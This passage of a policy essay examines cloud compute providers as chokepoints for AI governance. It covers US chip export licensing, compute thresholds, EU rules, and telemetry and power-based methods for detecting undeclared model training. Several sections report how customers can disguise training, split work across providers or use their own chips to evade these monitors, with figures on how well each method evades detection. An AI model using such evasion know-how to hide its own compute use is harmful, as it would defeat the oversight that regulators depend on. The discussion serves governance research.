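Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centres' customers are. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers chips sent there too likely to end up with companies that shouldn't have them. An earlier version of the rule reportedly included Norway and South Africa. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them, so an Amazon data centre in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

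BIS also threatens consequences, such as import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion. That gives their governments a reason to supervise data centres themselves. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026) reports that Indonesia has promised to enforce the rule, and that Malaysia is considering a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them and which chips they import.

According to Huxiu, a violation can lead to a civil fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If the 1,000 chips in the example cost $25,000 each, the fine could reach $50 million. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also bar a company from trading in anything covered by US export rules.

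Banks may add to the pressure. Huxiu notes that some data centres in the region have borrowed on the strength of contracts with ByteDance and Tencent. If those customers could lose access, lenders may reconsider the loans or demand more protection.

### How much can a company do with 760 chips?

The threshold is low by the standards of leading AI companies. The 760 H100s needed to reach it are less than 1% of the chips in one of the 100,000-chip systems that Shilov describes. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, they would need over ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 are enough.

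But a company can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same TPP. A customer with 760 H100s could do that much work in about five months. The reported figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026. Still, the comparison shows that the threshold limits the size and speed of a project but doesn't keep Chinese companies from training large models abroad.

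TPP and total operations measure different things. Compare two customers, one renting 700 H100s for two years and the other 7,000 for a day:

| | 700 chips for two years | 7,000 chips for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 11.1 million TPP | 110.6 million TPP |
| Chip-hours | 12.3 million | 168,000 |
| Above the November rule's threshold? | No | Yes |

The first customer gets 73 times as much computing done but stays below the limit. A threshold based on total operations, as Egan and Heim proposed, would rank the first customer above the second. Capacity has a practical advantage for BIS, because the seller has to know whether it needs a licence before it ships the chips, and it can't know then how many hours a customer will use them.

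### Keeping chips from China or watching for danger?

The November rule and the research proposals both depend on compute providers knowing their customers, but for different reasons. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on the chips. It applies according to where the customer is headquartered, so a Shanghai company that rents 1,000 chips to forecast the weather is covered, while a London company that trains a model capable of designing weapons isn't.

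Egan and Heim wanted to find anyone developing a dangerous model, wherever they were based. Their threshold would have been much higher than BIS's, so it would have affected far fewer customers, but these would have included American ones. Their aims overlap with BIS's, because Egan and Heim also wanted to deny large amounts of compute to some Chinese organisations, and BIS justifies its rule partly by the danger that other countries could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

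The rule could also make wider oversight easier to introduce later. To comply, data centres outside the United States will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, measure how much capacity each customer uses and sometimes check what it is for. A government that wanted to watch for dangerous AI would need most of the same information. But once a data centre has established that a customer comes from a country that isn't on the list, the rule gives it no reason to collect this information. The rule also doesn't require anyone to assess how dangerous a model is.

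### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop AI models and those that use them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission. The Act doesn't require the company that rented out the chips to identify the developer or confirm how many operations the training took.

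A developer that underreported its compute could therefore escape notice unless the Commission had another source of information, such as a provider's bills. At 40% efficiency, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 7 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. In 2024, when the Act was still a proposal, Heim and colleagues criticised both it and Executive Order 14110 for lacking practical ways to find violations, such as random inspections.

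European compute providers have other duties. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires cloud and data centre companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. This covers part of the securer's role, though legislators didn't write the directive specifically for AI. Heim and colleagues also mention European laws on personal data, terrorist content and images of child abuse that affect how providers handle their customers' material. None of these laws requires a provider to report that a customer has started training a very large model.

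## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Compute providers are promising control points for the largest AI projects, which need thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months. They are much weaker ones for someone who needs only a few chips, or who already has a model and a machine to run it on.

### Closer to the banks or to the ISPs?

Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods that Levchenko and colleagues studied, whereas it took 50 ISPs to account for half of the world's infected machines. Compute providers are closer in number to those three banks than to the ISPs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. A 2023 post on the blog Interconnected put the number of banks in the United States at more than 4,000 but listed only seven American cloud companies as mattering for AI.

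The cloud market is concentrated for a reason closer to the ISPs' than to the banks'. Three banks handled nearly all the spam business because few others would take it. Large ISPs had most of the infected machines because they had most of the customers, and the big cloud companies are large because data centres are cheaper to run at scale. Their market share is therefore not a measure of their share of the misuse, which nobody has measured. Companies with 60% of the spending might have only 20% of the harmful use if offenders prefer small providers that check their customers less.

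This matters less for the biggest projects, since few companies can supply them. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million. A provider making a sale that large can afford to find out who owns the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the extra checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports. The provider could then be what Kraakman calls a chaperone as well as a bouncer.

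### What can a provider see?

Like an ISP, a compute provider can learn a good deal without reading its customers' data, as this summary of the analysis by Heim and colleagues shows:

| Information | What it could reveal | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
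| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are training a model or running one | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| Code and training data | What the model is for | Providers normally can't inspect these |

Software can use such signs to classify the work. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy, but note that researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than in a real data centre. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

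In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) got better results using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, their classifier recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

In the study, 867 of the runs were training. If undeclared training is rare, most flags will be wrong, as they were at the invented payment company. Suppose customers declare 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and 100 of them are really training. The classifier would catch 99 of those, but it would also flag about 300 jobs that customers had declared honestly. A provider could manage this if it checked only customers with thousands of chips and asked them for an explanation before reporting anyone.

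Customers may also disguise their work, though this is difficult because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise. Their classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that was spread over several chips. But it caught only 43 to 87% when the disguise was unfamiliar and its designer had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, so the results may not apply to clusters with thousands of chips.

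Even a perfect classifier would show only that a customer was training a model. A home computer that sends thousands of emails an hour is almost certainly infected, but a cluster that trains a model for a month is probably doing something legal that its owner intended. Infected machines also attack strangers, who can report them to the ISP, while a training run affects nobody outside the building who might report it.

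Detecting misuse of a finished model usually requires some knowledge of what people ask it to do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider two methods, inspecting requests automatically and looking for unusual patterns of computing. Inspection is more practical when the cloud company runs the model itself than when it only rents chips to the customer. Looking for weaknesses in software, for example, can take a lot of computing, but they doubt that it would stand out from ordinary use. They see more promise in combining the two methods. A suspicious request together with a sudden rise in computing might justify opening particular records, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for both.

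Nine of that paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services and might prefer lighter obligations for providers. But Heim and colleagues had similar doubts about inspecting rented chips.

### How quickly could a customer move?

A spammer could replace a domain in minutes and a bank in days or weeks. How long it takes to replace a cloud provider depends on how much compute the customer needs. Someone who rents eight chips can probably replace them the same day. A developer that needs 50,000 chips with fast connections between them has to find a provider with that many free, then move its data and set everything up again.

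By the formula in the first section, a customer that needs two months to switch providers loses far more than one that needs a day. The same provider could therefore be a chokepoint for a large developer but not for a small one.

A large customer can get around a strict provider by going to a cloud company in another country, as Chinese developers did when they rented American chips in Southeast Asia, or by buying its own chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records and the power to suspend accounts as usable now, but neither covers privately owned chips. Meters built into the chips could. According to an estimate Ansari cites, such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

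The cost of chips is a serious obstacle for most offenders, since 10,000 chips at $25,000 each would come to $250 million before the building and electricity. It is much less of an obstacle for a government, or for companies such as Google and Meta, which already own their data centres.

A customer might also divide its work between providers, much as people split a large bank transfer to avoid having it reported. Rahman and Tajdari point out that to detect this, each provider would have to recognise the part of the work on its own chips. The providers would then have to compare records. Training across distant sites is also becoming easier. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Such models are small, but the method weakens the assumption that a large project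 must be in one place.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with a suitable machine can run it. Once people have copies, the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an argument by a scholar named Alexander that efficient open-weight models make control through compute partly obsolete, because people no longer need a few large cloud companies to run them.

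Falling computing requirements support this argument. According to Ansari, the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding tests. If that continued for three years, a model that takes 70 million chip-hours to train today would take about 2.6 million. A customer at the threshold of the US government's November rule, with about 760 H100 chips, could train it in five months. Although better models would exist by then, a model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous.

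Models also improve after training, and a threshold based on training would miss these improvements. Goemans and colleagues call them "non-model gains". They can come from using more computing power while the model runs, from tools that others build around it, or from special data that the developer never had. For example, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

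But someone has to supply the extra computing every time the model runs, so compute providers regain some of their importance. Ansari similarly argues that operators who run models on their own machines still have to go through a large platform to reach commercial scale, and that the platform can limit their use.

The strength of that reply depends on how much computing the harm requires. Suppose an open-weight model runs on eight chips. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon needs one copy for a few hours and doesn't need a cloud company. A gang that wants 5,000 copies to talk to fraud victims around the clock needs 40,000 chips, and few companies could rent it that many. If a later version runs on one chip, the gang needs only 5,000 chips. Alexander's argument therefore holds for the person but is, for now, too pessimistic about the gang.

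A government could run those 40,000 chips itself. Ansari assesses 20 ways of controlling models while they run, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial use. Thirteen of the 20 would work adequately against an unskilled user, but none would against a state-level operator with its own systems. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked readiness for seven of the methods and gave the same rating for five. The finding about state-level operators is still plausible, because most of the methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the machines.

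### Disasters are hard to count

Van Eeten and colleagues could compare ISPs because a single spam trap recorded 138 million addresses. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, are rare or have never happened, so researchers can't compare how many occur at each provider.

Waiting for results would not help much, because a decade without an AI disaster would be almost no evidence that customer checks had worked. If the chance of a disaster were 1% each year and the checks halved it, the chance of a disaster-free decade would be about 90% without the checks and 95% with them.

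Other AI misuse, such as fraud and fake nudes, is common enough that cases can be counted. But controls that work against it may not work against rarer harms. A check that stops a phisher with a stolen credit card might not stop a government agency with a convincing front company.

### Most large projects are lawful

Few people defend botnets, and even the owners of infected computers would want the infection removed. Most large AI projects, by contrast, are lawful, and many of the people they affect want them. A provider that refused every customer above a compute threshold would mainly stop useful work, so crossing the threshold is a better reason to keep records or ask questions than to refuse service.

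The leading developers are also much easier to find than spammers or malware writers. A company that spends $140 million on a training run usually has an address, assets and lawyers, so a government can regulate it directly. Kraakman's first condition, that no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoer, is therefore harder to meet.

The case for making compute providers responsible for what developers do is weaker when the developers are well known. Providers could still check whether such a developer had reported its computing use truthfully, as an employer's records help a tax office check a worker's return. The case for giving providers a larger role is stronger when the developer is hidden behind other companies or beyond the reach of the law.

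### Can a cloud company police its partners and rivals?

A cloud company may profit from an AI developer's success, whereas an ISP gains nothing from its customers' infections and a spammers' bank earned only its fees. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

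Suppose a provider earns $200 million a year in profit from renting chips to a developer worth $100 billion, and also owns a tenth of that developer. If reporting a violation would reduce the developer's value by 5%, the provider would lose $500 million on its shares, even if the developer remained a customer.

The provider may also compete with the developer. Google, for example, rents out chips and builds its own models. It already knows how much computing a rival rents from it. A duty to investigate would also give it a reason to ask what the rival was doing and an excuse to delay service.

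Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks on providers, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on the closest partnerships. A regulator would also want evidence that doesn't come from the provider, because the provider controls the software that reports the chips' readings and could falsify them.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. From these recordings, they could distinguish training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69%. But an inspector would need physical access to the chips, and they tested only one chip.

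*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes measuring a whole building's power use. During training, chips typically alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results about once a second, which produces a rhythm in the power supply. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site monitored all day would produce about three false alarms.

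Monitoring power use for a whole day detects AI training more reliably than monitoring it for five minutes. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result. These figures are promising, but the power data were modelled, not measured in a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use also sets off the alarm.

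### Who should have to prove their identity?

The objections to customer checks are strongest when the checks cover everyone. The US proposal of January 2024 covered all foreign customers. Heim and colleagues note criticism that such broad checks would do little against cyberattacks, invade privacy and make American companies less competitive. Goemans and colleagues cite the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which similarly objects that customer checks conflict with privacy rules.

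Checks on the few customers who could train a leading model are easier to defend, because nearly all of these customers are companies and European privacy law mainly protects individuals. This defence is weaker once providers monitor how people use finished models. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, which is more intrusive than recording how many chips a company rents.

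Foreign customers also have reason to worry about where the information goes. In 2022, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help the state. A European developer might therefore move to a European provider, even if it had nothing to hide. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government. That would ease the concern but require an agreement with each country. European courts have already struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

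Interconnected supported customer checks but expected them to strengthen the largest cloud companies, which already have the staff to comply because they serve banks. It noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted such checks. It argued that the amount of computing was the wrong trigger for them, since a small job for a terrorist group matters more than a large one for an ordinary company.

That is a good reason to check all customers against sanctions lists, which is fairly cheap, but it isn't a reason to drop the threshold, because a list can't identify an unknown company with a dangerous project. A threshold can at least bring a large project to someone's attention, and it spares small customers the more intrusive questions.

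### What could researchers measure now?

Researchers could study common kinds of AI misuse, such as automated fraud and websites that make fake nudes, much as they studied spam from ISPs. They would identify the company that supplied the computing for each confirmed case, then divide each provider's number of cases by the chip-hours it sold. Without that adjustment, the largest providers would probably top the list, as the largest ISPs did.

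The cases would have to come from victims, police or independent researchers. If providers counted their own cases, the providers that looked hardest would appear to be the worst. Some offenders would use their own machines, so the results would need a separate group for cases with no provider, as van Eeten and colleagues separated ISPs from other networks.

Providers could test customer checks the way ISPs tested quarantine. They could randomly assign new customers to either a basic identity check or the same check plus questions about ownership and purpose, then compare confirmed abuse over the following year. They should also record how many honest customers gave up or were delayed. If 1% of customers are normally abusive, reliably detecting a fall to 0.5% would take about 4,700 customers in each group. A trial of that size is feasible for ordinary accounts, but too few companies train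 the largest models to test the checks on them this way.

For those companies, an auditor could test the detectors instead. It could run training jobs on a provider's chips without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many of the jobs they found and how many other customers they wrongly suspected. Metering power at a working data centre would show whether the method that Kimpson and colleagues simulated works in practice.

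Replacement cost is probably the easiest to measure. Every few months, researchers could ask providers in several countries how soon they could supply 100, 1,000 or 10,000 linked chips, and at what price. Levchenko and colleagues did much the same with payment accounts.
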